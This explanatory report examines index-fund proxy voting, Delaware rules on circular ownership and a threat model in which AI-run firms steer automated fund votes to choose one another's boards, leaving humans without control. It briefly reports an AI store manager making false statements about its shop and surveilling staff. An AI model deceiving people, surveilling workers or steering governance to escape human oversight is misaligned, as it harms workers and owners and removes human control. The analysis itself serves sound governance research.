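# Automated voting by index funds and the question of whether AI-run firms could come to govern one another

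## How a saver's shares are voted, and what a closed ownership loop is

An index fund, or passive fund, holds the shares in a published index such as the S&P 500 in fixed proportions and does not choose among companies. Millions of people keep retirement savings in such funds, mostly because their fees are low. Shares carry votes as well as dividends, so a fund that holds shares in 500 companies receives 500 ballots a year. Savers almost never see these ballots, which are filled in by the fund manager's employees, often on the advice of a specialist firm. Software does a growing part of this work.

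Companies are handing more of their decisions to AI. An AI-run firm is one whose main management decisions are made by AI systems, even if humans hold office in it. If AI systems also decided the votes on passive savers' shares, AI-run firms might come to choose one another's boards, with humans still owning the shares but no human actively deciding anything. Whether that could happen depends first on details of company law. Most of the evidence is American, and the law is mainly that of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

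### From the saver to the ballot

A nurse with $10,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund has nearly all of the economic interest in the shares her money buys, because her savings grow if the companies do well and shrink if they do badly. She can't vote those shares, because the fund owns them and she owns only a slice of the fund. Staff at the fund's manager vote instead, and that manager is most likely one of the Big Three (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds). According to *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026), about a dozen people at the three firms cast these votes for millions of savers.

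The fund is a legal entity with its own board, and the right to vote starts with the fund, although the company's register usually shows another name. Quimbee's *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz*, a brief of a 2010 Delaware case, explains that only owners on the register may vote, and that for many shares this owner is the Depository Trust Company, which holds them for banks and brokers, who hold them for their clients. The depository makes no voting decisions and passes its authority down this chain by proxy, a permission to vote on someone else's behalf. In Delaware, a proxy lapses after three years unless its terms provide for longer, so one proxy can cover many meetings.

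The fund manager comes next, and its client is the fund. Under the *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which adds to 2019 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, the fund's board sets how much voting authority to offer the manager, and the manager is free to decline it. A manager that accepts owes the fund a duty of care, which includes checking that its votes do not rest on materially wrong or incomplete information, and a duty of loyalty, which includes disclosing conflicts of interest. The manager's own economic interest is its fee, which Hu and colleagues say is typically 0.03% to 0.05% a year for an index fund, or $3 to $5 on the nurse's $10,000. The manager's stewardship team sets voting policy, talks to companies and decides the votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*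 (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) points out that the team has little insight into what individual savers would want.

Many managers also pay a proxy advisor, mainly ISS or Glass Lewis, for research and voting recommendations. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), the SEC's head of investment management, complained that these firms had gone from selling research to handling the whole voting process, and that they could influence company policy without owning any shares. This is a critic's account, but it describes the division of roles accurately. A proxy advisor has no money in the company and no vote of its own. It decides a vote only to the extent that nobody at the manager reviews its recommendation. Some investors do follow the recommendations without reviewing them, a practice known as robo-voting.

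Software can do the same job. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported from Daly's speech that managers may use AI to help them decide, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement. Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* adds that a manager keeps its duties to clients whether employees, a proxy advisor or an AI system determines the vote. A program has no economic interest and no standing under Delaware law, which lets a shareholder authorise "another person or persons" to vote. The vote therefore legally remains that of the firm running the program, even if the program decides it.

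At the end of the chain, the company counts shares. A "for" vote has the same weight whether an analyst spent a week on it or a default setting produced it, and the ballot doesn't show which.

### What the votes decide

The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* requires a company to hold an annual meeting to elect directors. Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. If 13 months pass without a meeting, any shareholder can ask a court to order one. Shareholders also vote on mergers, changes to the charter, executive pay (usually as advice only) and proposals from other shareholders. Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* covers 21,208 resolutions over three years at large and mid-sized American companies alone.

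Electing the board is the most important vote shareholders cast, because they do not manage the company themselves. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* (2024) gives that power to the board, which runs the company itself or through people it directs. The board hires and fires the chief executive, decides whether to pursue a merger and can call special meetings, and it normally acts by a majority of the directors present. Someone who can fill most of the seats therefore controls nearly everything else the company does, which is not true of someone who can only win votes on pay or climate disclosure. In an AI-run firm, the board could also remove the AI system, so it matters a great deal who elects the board.

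The default rule for electing directors is plurality voting, under which the candidates with the most votes take the seats. Most elections are uncontested, meaning the board nominates one person for each seat and nobody runs against them. *Election of Directors* (Reder, 2009) explains that a nominee in an uncontested election wins with even one vote, however many shareholders withhold theirs. If 1,000 shares are represented at the meeting and the holders of 999 withhold their votes, a single vote for the nominee from the remaining share is enough to elect them.

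*Delaware's Flexible Approach to Majority Voting for Directors* (McBride and Bissell, 2018) discusses the alternative, a majority standard, which requires a nominee to win a majority (usually of the votes cast) and not just more votes than anyone else. Even under this standard, a sitting director who loses generally stays until there is a successor. Companies can prevent this by having directors sign irrevocable letters of resignation in advance, which Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* describes as a way to "jerry-rig" a majority requirement. If shareholders themselves adopt a bylaw setting the standard, the board cannot repeal it.

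The voting standard affects how much a large passive holder's vote matters. Suppose a fund has 20% of the votes, and other shareholders cast 45% for a director and 35% against. Under a majority standard, the fund decides the outcome, because the director wins 65 to 35 if it votes in favor and loses 45 to 55 if it votes against. In an uncontested plurality election, the director wins either way, so the fund's opposition only registers disapproval.

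Votes count only if the meeting has a quorum, the minimum share of the votes that must be present, in person or by proxy, for it to do business. Delaware's default is a majority of the shares entitled to vote. A company may set a lower figure, but not below one third. The test applies once per meeting. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Mirroring the Market* (2026) notes that a shareholder who votes on any one item is present for all of them. A ballot marked "abstain" therefore counts toward the quorum, but an unreturned ballot does not. Passive funds matter less to quorums than their size might suggest. The SEC cites a finding that about 3% of meetings would miss their quorum if index funds stayed away. When a court orders an overdue meeting, the shares represented there are a quorum, however few they are.

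### Profits without votes

A share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a say in who runs it, and lawyers have long known how to separate the two. The most common method is the dual-class company. An opinion from the Delaware Courts describes the typical form, in which the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and insiders keep Class B shares with ten. If insiders hold 20 of every 100 shares, all Class B, they have 200 votes to the public's 80, which gives them 71% of the votes but a claim on only 20% of the profits.

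The index fund separates the same two rights differently. The nurse's shares are ordinary shares with full votes, but her fund's manager casts those votes while she receives the profits.

### Two firms that own each other

A closed ownership loop is a set of firms that own enough of one another's shares that no outside shareholder can control any of them. In the simplest case, two firms, A and B, each own 51% of the other. B's management casts 51% of the votes at A's annual meeting and so picks A's board, and A's management picks B's board in the same way. Human shareholders own the other 49% of each firm, so they cannot outvote the 51% block even if they all vote together.

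Those humans still get the money, even though they elect no directors. If both firms pay out everything they receive, all the earnings eventually reach the outside shareholders. Of each dollar A earns, 49 cents go to A's outside shareholders and 51 cents to B. B pays about 25 of those cents to its own outside shareholders and sends about 26 back to A, which splits them in the same proportions. Summing all the rounds, A's outside shareholders receive 0.49 / (1 − 0.51²), or about 66 cents, and B's receive the remaining 34.

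Delaware law does not allow this. Under section 160(c) of the Delaware Code, if one company holds a majority of the votes in another, any shares the second company owns in the first cannot be voted or counted towards a quorum. Allen (1987), in *Speiser v. Baker*, traced the idea through American courts back to 1826, and quoted an 1888 ruling by William Howard Taft, later Chief Justice, against "entrusting to persons in power the means of keeping themselves in power".

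When each firm owns a majority of the other, it is unclear how the rule applies, because each seems to cancel the other's votes. Chandler (2001), in *In re Best Lock Corporation Shareholder Litigation*, took up the question for the first time in Delaware, in a dispute over three lock companies said to own one another in a circle. The minority shareholders argued that every block in the circle lost its vote, which would have given them control of two of the companies. Chandler disagreed, reasoning that the bottom company could not vote its shares in the top one, and that shares without a vote do not make their holder a majority owner under the rule. The companies higher up therefore kept their votes in the ones below. Applied to A and B, this means that only one of the two managements can vote its block in the other firm. Chandler's case had a clear parent company at the top, and his reasoning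 does not settle which of two perfectly matched firms would keep its vote. Either way, the loop is no longer closed. If B cannot vote its block in A, for example, A's outside shareholders alone elect A's board, and through that board they also control B.

A larger ring of firms can avoid the majority test in section 160(c). If four firms each own 17% of each of the other three, every firm is 51% owned by the others, but no firm holds a majority of any other. A court might still stop the arrangement. In *Speiser v. Baker*, two men owned less than 35% of the equity of a listed company, Health-Chem, but controlled it through a second company, Health Med, which held 42% of Health-Chem's shares. Health-Chem in turn owned 95% of Health Med's equity, but in preferred stock that carried only about 9% of the votes. Allen held that, on the facts alleged, Health Med's shares in Health-Chem belonged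 to Health-Chem itself and could not be voted, and that the arrangement might also breach the duty of loyalty that those in control owe to the other shareholders. But he relied on the 95% stake, so his reasoning may not extend to stakes as small as 17%.

Index funds could indirectly produce a similar result even if no firm owned shares in another. The nurse and people like her own A and B through their funds and keep all the profits. The fund manager holds the votes and lets software decide them, and the managements of A and B have some way to influence what the software recommends. If that influence were strong enough, the firms would form a control loop, meaning a set of firms whose managements jointly determine the votes that choose their own boards, whoever owns the shares. Section 160(c) would not apply, because it depends on who owns the company that holds the shares. It also expressly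 exempts stock that a corporation votes in a fiduciary capacity, that is, for someone else's benefit, which is roughly how a manager votes savers' shares.

Such a loop would be more fragile than one built on ownership. In an ownership loop, A and B's outside shareholders are outvoted however hard they try. On the indirect route, the votes still belong to funds with human boards, and to managers with human staff, who could take them back at any time. The loop exists only if there is no active human principal, meaning a person who can direct or override a vote and uses judgement in doing so. The nurse has no such power under the usual arrangement. The fund's board and the stewardship team do, so whether the loop exists depends largely on how often they use it.

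## The argument, premise by premise

Index funds could create a control loop only if several separate conditions involving funds, voting software and companies were all met at once. This section defines three terms and then lists those conditions.

In an AI-run firm, AI systems decide questions such as what to sell, whom to hire and where to invest. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI-run firm there would still have a human board. A firm counts as AI-run if its human directors and officers almost always approve what the AI system proposes. If they regularly refuse or rewrite its proposals, they are running the firm with AI help. Many companies would fall in between.

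A vote has an active human principal only if someone has power over it and uses judgement in deciding it. An employee at the fund manager who clicks "approve" on 500 ballots in an afternoon has the power but doesn't use judgement. If that employee reads ten of the ballots and thinks about them, only those ten votes have an active human principal. Someone who writes a voting policy ("oppose directors who skip a quarter of the meetings") also uses judgement, but only on the votes that the policy settles.

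In a control loop, the firms' managements jointly determine the votes on their own boards. Every management tries to persuade its investors, and some succeed, but managements determine the votes only if, between them, they can usually get the boards they want.

### The five premises

1. Passive funds' votes often decide who sits on company boards.
2. AI systems cast those votes, and no human uses judgement on them.
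3. AI systems also run the companies whose boards are up for election.
4. The votes depend on those companies, or on the AI systems that run them.
5. No other human with power over the companies steps in.

If all five hold, the companies' AI managements in effect choose one another's boards, while humans still own the shares and collect the profits.

There is already decent evidence that index funds' votes can decide outcomes. Hart, Landemore and Zingales write in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (2026) that a few index funds have substantial voting power in all the leading American companies. Hu and colleagues looked at more than 600,000 ballot items from 2005 to 2025 and found that thousands of results would have flipped if index funds had voted as proxy advisors or managements recommended, though most would have stayed the same.

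The evidence on AI voting is newer. Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) discusses a large US financial institution that dropped proxy advisors and now uses an internal AI system to guide its votes. People may still decide those votes, so the example doesn't establish that AI decides them, as the argument requires. The last two premises need the closest scrutiny, because companies have several ways to influence their voters, and fund boards, regulators and courts can intervene.

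Dropping each premise changes the conclusion in a different way. If the funds' votes rarely decided anything, other shareholders would choose the boards. If someone at the fund manager judged each vote, that person would be choosing them. If humans ran the companies, a loop could still form, but it would consist of human executives keeping one another in office. Mutual control therefore doesn't require AI managers, though the further claim that no human is deciding anything does.

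Each premise may also hold only some of the time, and the conclusion needs all of them to hold together. Suppose that an index fund's vote decides one board election in ten, that software settles half of the fund's votes with no human judgement, and that companies can steer the software one time in five. If these rates are independent, the companies decide 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 of the elections, or one in a hundred, even if nobody steps in afterwards. The numbers are invented, and the real factors are probably not independent. A fund manager's staff are most likely to read the close, contested elections, which would push the figure lower.

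### Two firms, one fund and three outcomes

In a simple example, one index fund holds 30% of the votes in each of two AI-run firms, A and B. At each firm, a rival slate is challenging the current directors. Other shareholders cast 32% of all votes for the current directors and 38% for the rivals. The fund's AI voting system, meaning software built on AI models that recommends or casts the fund's votes, therefore decides both elections. The current directors win 62 to 38 if it backs them and lose 68 to 32 if it backs the rivals. No human at the fund looks at the ballots, and nobody else intervenes.

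Suppose the system backs the current directors unless the company has had to restate its accounts. Both boards then win every year, and both AI managements stay in charge. But neither management has any say over the other, so A's management would have no way to get a different board at B if it wanted one. Without the premise that the votes depend on the companies, the argument can show only that the managers would be unchecked.

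The worry about unchecked managers is older than AI. Coates (2024) sets out the usual view that the people who control index funds gain almost nothing personally from making a company more valuable, so they have an incentive to leave its board and managers alone. Coates also warns against comparing index funds with a sole owner, because the funds mostly replaced scattered shareholders, who were never good at supervising anyone. *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (2025) goes back to early English corporations and argues that the proxy system has long helped managements keep control while limiting human shareholders' role. AI managers would inherit this freedom from supervision without needing to conspire to get it.

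Now suppose that the voting system ranks the candidates itself. Its developer has trained it, on purpose or by accident, to favour directors who spend heavily on automation, and it replaces both boards with people who will. A single voting system then controls both firms, and their managements can do nothing about it. Whoever sets the system's preferences has the real power. If that person sets them deliberately, a human is in charge after all, though not one the savers would recognise. An engineer could change the case of unchecked managers into this one by editing a single rule, because the system's 30% was already enough to decide the votes.

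Mutual control requires the votes to respond to the managements. Say the two firms trade with each other, and the voting system relies on reports from a company's main customers and suppliers to judge how well its directors are doing. A's AI management writes the report on B, and B's writes the report on A. If A's management prefers the rival slate at B, it sends a bad report, the fund's 30% shifts to the rivals, and they win. B's management can do the same to A. The two could also exchange good reports, and then neither board would ever lose. The human owners, the number of shares and everyone else's votes are the same as before.

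One way to tell mutual control from the other outcomes is to imagine replacing A's management with one that has different aims and changing nothing else. Control is mutual if A's new management can get a different board at B, and B's management has the same power over A. Management must be able to direct the influence. A price war started by A wouldn't count, even if it cost B's directors their seats, because A would have no say over who replaced them.

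One case is harder to classify. Suppose each company can sway only the vote on its own board, for instance by writing its annual report in a style that the voting system rates highly. Each company's management then keeps its own board in place. This is worse than ordinary unchecked management, because managers can stay even when the system's rules should have removed them, but no firm controls another. It is also easier to bring about than mutual control, since no firm needs to care who runs any other.

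In the other case, A, B and the fund all use the same AI model. The fund's voting system might favour the same directors as A's and B's managements because it weighs the evidence in the same way, without any communication between them. The votes then depend on the AI that runs the firms, as the argument requires. But if A switched to another developer's model, the vote at B would not change, so this looks more like one system controlling every firm, with the model's developer at the top, than firms governing one another. That interpretation depends largely on whether three copies of a model count as one manager or three. *How to Count AIs* addresses that kind of question for legal liability, but company law has no settled answer.

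### Earlier warnings about automated companies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work to run. AI weakens both. In business, competition drives this change, because a company that keeps close human oversight decides more slowly than one that hands its decisions to AI, and so may lose its market.

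Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "absolute" disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps through owning capital, but have less say in economic decisions. A nurse whose fund grows every year while AI-run firms choose their own boards would fit the relative form. Yet the paper treats capital mainly as a source of income and doesn't discuss shareholder votes or index funds. It does mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", and it cites an essay by Beren Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth.

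Critics of the paper doubted that owners would let this happen. If AI systems did what their users wanted, the critics said, shareholders and directors could ask whether a new arrangement would take away their power, and vote against it if so. Defenders answered with a thought experiment in which two teams compete, one telling its AI to make the team as powerful as possible and the other adding the condition that its humans stay in charge. They expected the unconstrained team to win, with its humans no longer in control. The critics asked why both teams couldn't survive. The condition might also be only a slight disadvantage.

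The critics' reply relies on shareholders voting to protect themselves. Index funds weaken it because the savers who would lose influence have no vote, and the fund staff who vote lose little personally if they vote badly. The reply still has force for founders, executives with large stakes and others who hold shares directly, since they would have both a reason to object and the votes to do so.

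Another criticism comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which calls itself a "mechanism-based critique" of gradual scenarios. It observes that these scenarios all assume AI will progress without interruption while humans slowly lose influence. The voting argument's mechanism is at least specific. A reader can check how many votes a fund has, or who looked at a ballot, without first predicting how AI will affect civilisation.

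Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told an earlier and darker story about a "production web". Companies buy software to help managers, then find that it can replace them, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that refuse to automate fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another until they no longer need human workers or suppliers, and they keep maximising production until resources that humans need run out. In other versions, engineers are automated before managers, or banks automate to keep up, but the ending is the same. Critch concludes that the competitive pressure matters more than which company or AI system takes each step.

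The companies in this story still have human boards, whose members are "concerned and overwhelmed" and can't tell whether the companies still serve people. The firms form a loop by trading with one another, and votes play no part in it. An automated organisation gains control through shares only in a faster version of the story, where it buys controlling stakes in property companies with its own money. Critch also uses the phrase "control loop", but for the feedback from competition that keeps automation on course, not for how boards are elected.

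Critics asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every AI manager was loyal to its own company. A loyal AI chief executive would presumably explain the problem to the board. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to stop checking in because the meetings slowed the company down, and that every board would be wishing the others would slow down too. Humans could plausibly give up control this way without anyone taking it from them. But the argument depends heavily on the pressure to be fast, and a fund manager with weeks to consider an annual ballot is under less of that pressure than a company setting prices.

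The nearest precursor on ownership is Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and then comes to be owned by a venture capital fund run by an algorithm. Alexander was unsure that humans could really drop out, because a human must have put up the first money, which makes people "the stockholders of last resort". The index fund argument allows for this, because humans can be the final owners of every share and still have no part in the votes.

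Lawyers came to the idea of automated companies separately. In 1986 the law professor Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a "personless corporation". *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) summarises his claim that a fully automated company would pass a kind of Turing test, reinvesting its profits and sponsoring friendly politicians on time. The same survey describes Martin Petrin's prediction that AI would merge boards and managers into one "fused management". Shawn Bayern designed a structure in which a founder sets up two limited liability companies controlled by an autonomous system, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws, leaving no human in either. The voting rules that stop corporations from controlling themselves in this way often don't apply to limited liability companies, which aren't corporations.

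More recent proposals would openly give AI systems the owner's role. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that the governance of ordinary corporations ultimately rests on the rights of natural persons, and sketches an "A-corp" in which AI systems hold the cryptographic keys that confer ownership powers. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that managers' duties of loyalty and care matter less under extreme automation, because those duties govern how managers use their discretion. That may be right for a company that follows fixed instructions. But an AI agent that picks products and hires staff has a lot of discretion, so its owners would still need a way to remove it.

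Most parts of the argument have already been published. Research on corporate governance covers the funds' voting power and the weak incentives behind their votes, and writers on AI risk and company law discuss the AI-run firm. None of the works above combines the two. This report draws on separate sources to construct the claim that an AI voting system's decisions would depend on AI-run firms, and the step from that claim to firms choosing one another's boards. Both have received much less criticism than the rest of the argument.

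### How far AI runs businesses in 2026

Some very small businesses already meet the definition of an AI-run firm. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* describes a trial by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real settings. The company gave Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the concept, set the prices, found the stock and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says Luna effectively acts as the shop's chief executive.

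Andon Labs has since extended the idea to other shops and cafés. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO" above other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Humans still do the physical work, and Andon Labs has built in protections for them.

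The results so far are poor. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reported that the San Francisco shop had made only $2,000 in revenue at the time of writing, and quoted one founder as saying that Luna could do each task but might lack "something more strategic". An entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of staff and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, though an AI system wrote that summary. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and that the baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

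Outsiders have also found it easy to influence such agents. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes an earlier AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people quickly manipulated the agent in charge. An agent this easy to manipulate seems poorly suited to controlling other companies. These were early trials, however, and newer models are already more capable than the one behind Luna.

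In *Algorithmic entities*, LoPucki reports a consensus among legal scholars that anyone with the means can legally put an algorithm in control of a company. Argentina's government wants to go further and create a type of company for the purpose. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to do so in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Weeks, in *An AI for a CEO?*, reads an article that Milei published in June as making even human shareholders optional.

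The bill itself is more cautious, as it requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). A promoter who could lose everything they own if the company fails has a strong reason to watch its AI, so Argentina's "non-human" company might have a more attentive human behind it than many ordinary companies do. The bill had not become law by late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that it was a leap into the void.

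The 2026 trials show that AI can hold a chief executive's job in a shop with $2,000 in revenue, but they give no reason to think that it holds one at any of the large listed companies whose boards index funds help to elect. A listed company is more likely to become AI-run gradually, as its executives approve more of what an AI system proposes and change less of it. Outsiders would struggle to tell when this had happened, because the same people would hold the same titles. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, which would test the premise directly, but they offer no estimate.

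## How many votes index funds hold and how little they spend on them

Passive funds can decide board elections only if they hold enough votes, and estimates of their share vary widely. The most detailed come from two law professors, Bebchuk and Hirst (2022). In *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, they estimated that the Big Three together held 21.9% of a typical S&P 500 company at the end of 2021, up from 7.1% in 2000. Vanguard held 9.7%, BlackRock 7.7% and State Street 4.5%.

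Some newer estimates are lower. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) puts the three firms' holdings at roughly 15% to 16% of the S&P 500, and Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, puts them at roughly 20% of the US stock market. Hu and colleagues write that the three firms hold more than 25% of most S&P 500 firms, but the 2019 study they cite measured votes rather than shares.

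The estimates may not count the same things, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the Big Three have shrunk. Bebchuk and Hirst count everything the three firms manage, including funds whose managers choose the shares. In 2017 about a third of BlackRock's assets, a quarter of Vanguard's and a fifth of State Street's were outside index funds, so counting only index funds gives a smaller number. A BlackRock executive estimated that index funds from all managers held 17% of the US market at the end of 2018.

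The Big Three have a larger share of the votes than of the stock because they vote consistently and many other shareholders don't. Bebchuk and Hirst give two figures for the Big Three's share of votes cast in 2021, 24.9% in their introduction and 27.5% in a year-by-year table. The higher figure fits their other numbers better. They found that other investors voted about 73% of their shares in director elections from 2008 to 2017. At that rate, out of every 100 shares, other investors would hold 78.1 and cast 57 votes, while the Big Three would cast 21.9 votes, about 28% of the total.

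*Hidden power of the Big Three* (2017), by Jan Fichtner and two co-authors, found that the three managers, counted as one, were the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 firms. Their combined stake varies widely between companies. A Bloomberg article from 2020, quoted in NextDraft's *Rub Some Index On It*, put it at 35.5% of Host Hotels & Resorts but only 6.1% of Las Vegas Sands.

Bebchuk and Hirst project that these holdings will keep growing, and that the Big Three will cast 34.3% of S&P 500 votes in 2028 and 40.8% in 2038. Barbara Novick, then a vice chair of BlackRock, objected that the projection simply extends past growth, and that several of the largest managers of 2000 had since dropped out of the top ranks. Bebchuk and Hirst answered that index funds get cheaper to run as they get bigger, so newcomers struggle to catch up. The typical stake rose by 2.4 percentage points in the four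 years after 2017, close to the projected pace. The 2025 estimates use methods too different to show whether that pace continued.

Coates called the concern about this concentration the "problem of twelve". In a 2018 paper that Hu and colleagues quote, he predicted that control of most public companies would soon be "in the hands of a dozen or fewer people", and called this a "small 'c' constitutional challenge". Coates worried that these people would use their power too much, whereas Bebchuk and Hirst think they use it too little. Either way, if a dozen people decide a quarter of the votes at most large American companies, those dozen could hand the votes to software on their own.

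### What a manager earns from a better vote

Index funds charge such low fees that their managers have little reason to study a ballot. Suppose BlackRock holds 7.7% of a company worth $13 billion, a stake of about $1 billion. If careful research before a board election raised the company's value by 1%, or $130 million, BlackRock's clients would gain about $10 million. At a fee of 0.04%, BlackRock itself would earn an extra $4,000 a year, or $40,000 over a decade, which would pay for little of an analyst's time.

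The other $120 million would go to shareholders who paid nothing for the research, including the clients of Vanguard and State Street. BlackRock couldn't easily pass on the cost, because index funds compete mainly on price and a manager that raised its fees would lose clients. An active investor who thinks a board is failing can sell the shares, but an index fund must keep them for as long as the company stays in the index.

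Actual spending is about as low as this arithmetic suggests. Hu and colleagues cite 2019 figures from Bebchuk and Hirst. For every $1 billion invested in a company, BlackRock spent less than four working days and about $5,000 a year on stewardship, and Vanguard and State Street spent roughly half as much. Across all three firms, stewardship spending was less than 0.2% of fee income. At BlackRock's rate, a $50 million holding would get about an hour and a half of stewardship a year.

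BlackRock's stewardship team, the largest in the industry, had roughly seventy people. *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that BlackRock voted in 20,495 director elections in 2025. That is nearly 300 per team member, not counting votes on pay, mergers or shareholder proposals. Nobody could study that many candidates closely, so most decisions must come from general policies.

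Bebchuk and Hirst argue that managers also have reasons to side with company executives, because opposing them can lose a manager business, bring extra legal paperwork and provoke a political backlash. Between 2012 and 2018 the Big Three opposed an average of 3.1% of executive pay plans, while the three largest active managers opposed 9.0%. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) found that in 2025 the ten largest American managers, including the Big Three, backed company managements more often than the other 40 in its survey.

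CORPNET, the University of Amsterdam research group behind the 2017 study, argues that owners who can't sell, such as index funds, have stronger incentives to influence companies. Herrmann, McInnis and colleagues point out in *Decentralizing Voting Power* (2025) that a large manager can also share research among all its funds instead of paying for the same work many times. Defenders of the Big Three also reply that a reputation for good stewardship attracts clients. This is more doubtful, because a client who wants the benefit can get it from a cheaper fund that holds the same shares.

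The Big Three are so large that writing good general voting rules can make financial sense for them, even though studying the candidates at one company rarely does. BlackRock managed $4.9 trillion in index shares in 2022. If a voting rule that applied to every company raised their value by 0.1%, clients would gain $4.9 billion and BlackRock would earn about $2 million a year in extra fees, enough to pay several analysts. Software that applies such rules cheaply is attractive for the same reason, although it could also give staff more time for difficult elections.

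### A vote count on 100 shares

In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, passive funds hold 25, active investors (funds and institutions that choose which companies to own) hold 45, and retail investors (individuals who own shares directly) hold 30. Hu and colleagues cite research that puts retail turnout at 32% of shares, so the retail investors cast 9.6 votes. If everyone else votes, 79.6 votes are cast and a majority is anything over 39.8. The passive funds have 25 votes, so they need just over 14.8 more.

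| | 25 passive shares | 40 passive shares |
|---|---|---|
| Passive votes | 25 | 40 |
| Active votes | 45 | 30 |
| Retail votes | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Total votes cast | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Half of the votes cast | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Extra votes needed | just over 14.8 | none |

In the first case, the passive funds win if slightly more than a quarter of the other votes go their way. In the second, passive funds hold 40 shares and active investors hold 30, and the passive funds win on their own, but with only 0.2 of a vote more than half. If retail turnout rose from 32% to 34%, they would again need an ally.

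The first case is close to the typical large company. The second is a long way off for most, since Bebchuk and Hirst project that even in 2038 the Big Three will hold only 33.4% of S&P 500 shares. Index funds run by other managers would add to the passive total. But passive funds can have great influence without a majority, particularly where retail investors hold many shares and seldom vote. Axios' *Exxon's auto-vote plan may blunt activism* (2025) reports that retail investors make up 40% of Exxon's shareholder base and that the company hears from only a quarter of them.

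The count assumes one vote per share, so it doesn't apply to dual-class companies. It also assumes that passive funds vote all their shares, which has become less certain. In December 2026 the SEC said that managers of passive strategies may stop voting or abstain (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). If the passive funds in the first case didn't vote, 54.6 votes would remain, and the 45 active shares could decide the election by themselves.

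Most director elections aren't close enough for the Big Three's votes to change the result. Georgeson's *2025 Investor Voting Report* found that support for directors averaged 95.3% in 2025. Suppose the Big Three cast 27.5% of the votes, all for a director with that average support. If all three had voted against the director instead, support would have dropped to about 68%, and the director would still have won comfortably.

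Index funds' votes matter most when someone runs against the board. In 2015 the investment firm Trian Partners nominated its own candidates for the board of the chemical company DuPont, including Nelson Peltz, one of Trian's founders. Bebchuk and Hirst found that Peltz lost to the least popular of the company's candidates by 53.8 million votes. All three big managers had backed the company. Either BlackRock, with 57.2 million shares, or Vanguard, with 50.1 million, could have put Peltz on the board by switching its votes from that candidate to him, because each switched vote would have changed the margin by two.

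In contests like this one, the big managers usually side with the board. Goswami reports that in 2025 Vanguard backed 8.6% of the candidates who ran against company boards, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. The threat of opposition can still change how directors behave. Bebchuk and Hirst cite a study of advisory votes on executive pay in which 72% of companies that won with 65% to 70% support changed their pay plans anyway, compared with 32% of those that won with 70% to 75%.

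The first premise of the AI argument, that passive funds' votes often decide who sits on boards, is therefore too strong if applied to all elections. It is much more plausible for contested elections at large companies. These matter most to a control loop, because managements that wanted to choose one another's boards would need to win them.

### Whether the managers vote alike

The vote count above treats the passive funds as one voter, but they belong to several managers. If the 25 passive shares were divided in proportion to the Big Three's holdings in 2021, Vanguard would have about 11, BlackRock 9 and State Street 5. If BlackRock voted against the other two, they would have 16 votes and need nearly 24 more, or 43% of the votes from shareholders outside the Big Three. In the case with 40 passive shares, Vanguard and BlackRock would be 8 votes short if even State Street, the smallest of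 the three, voted against them.

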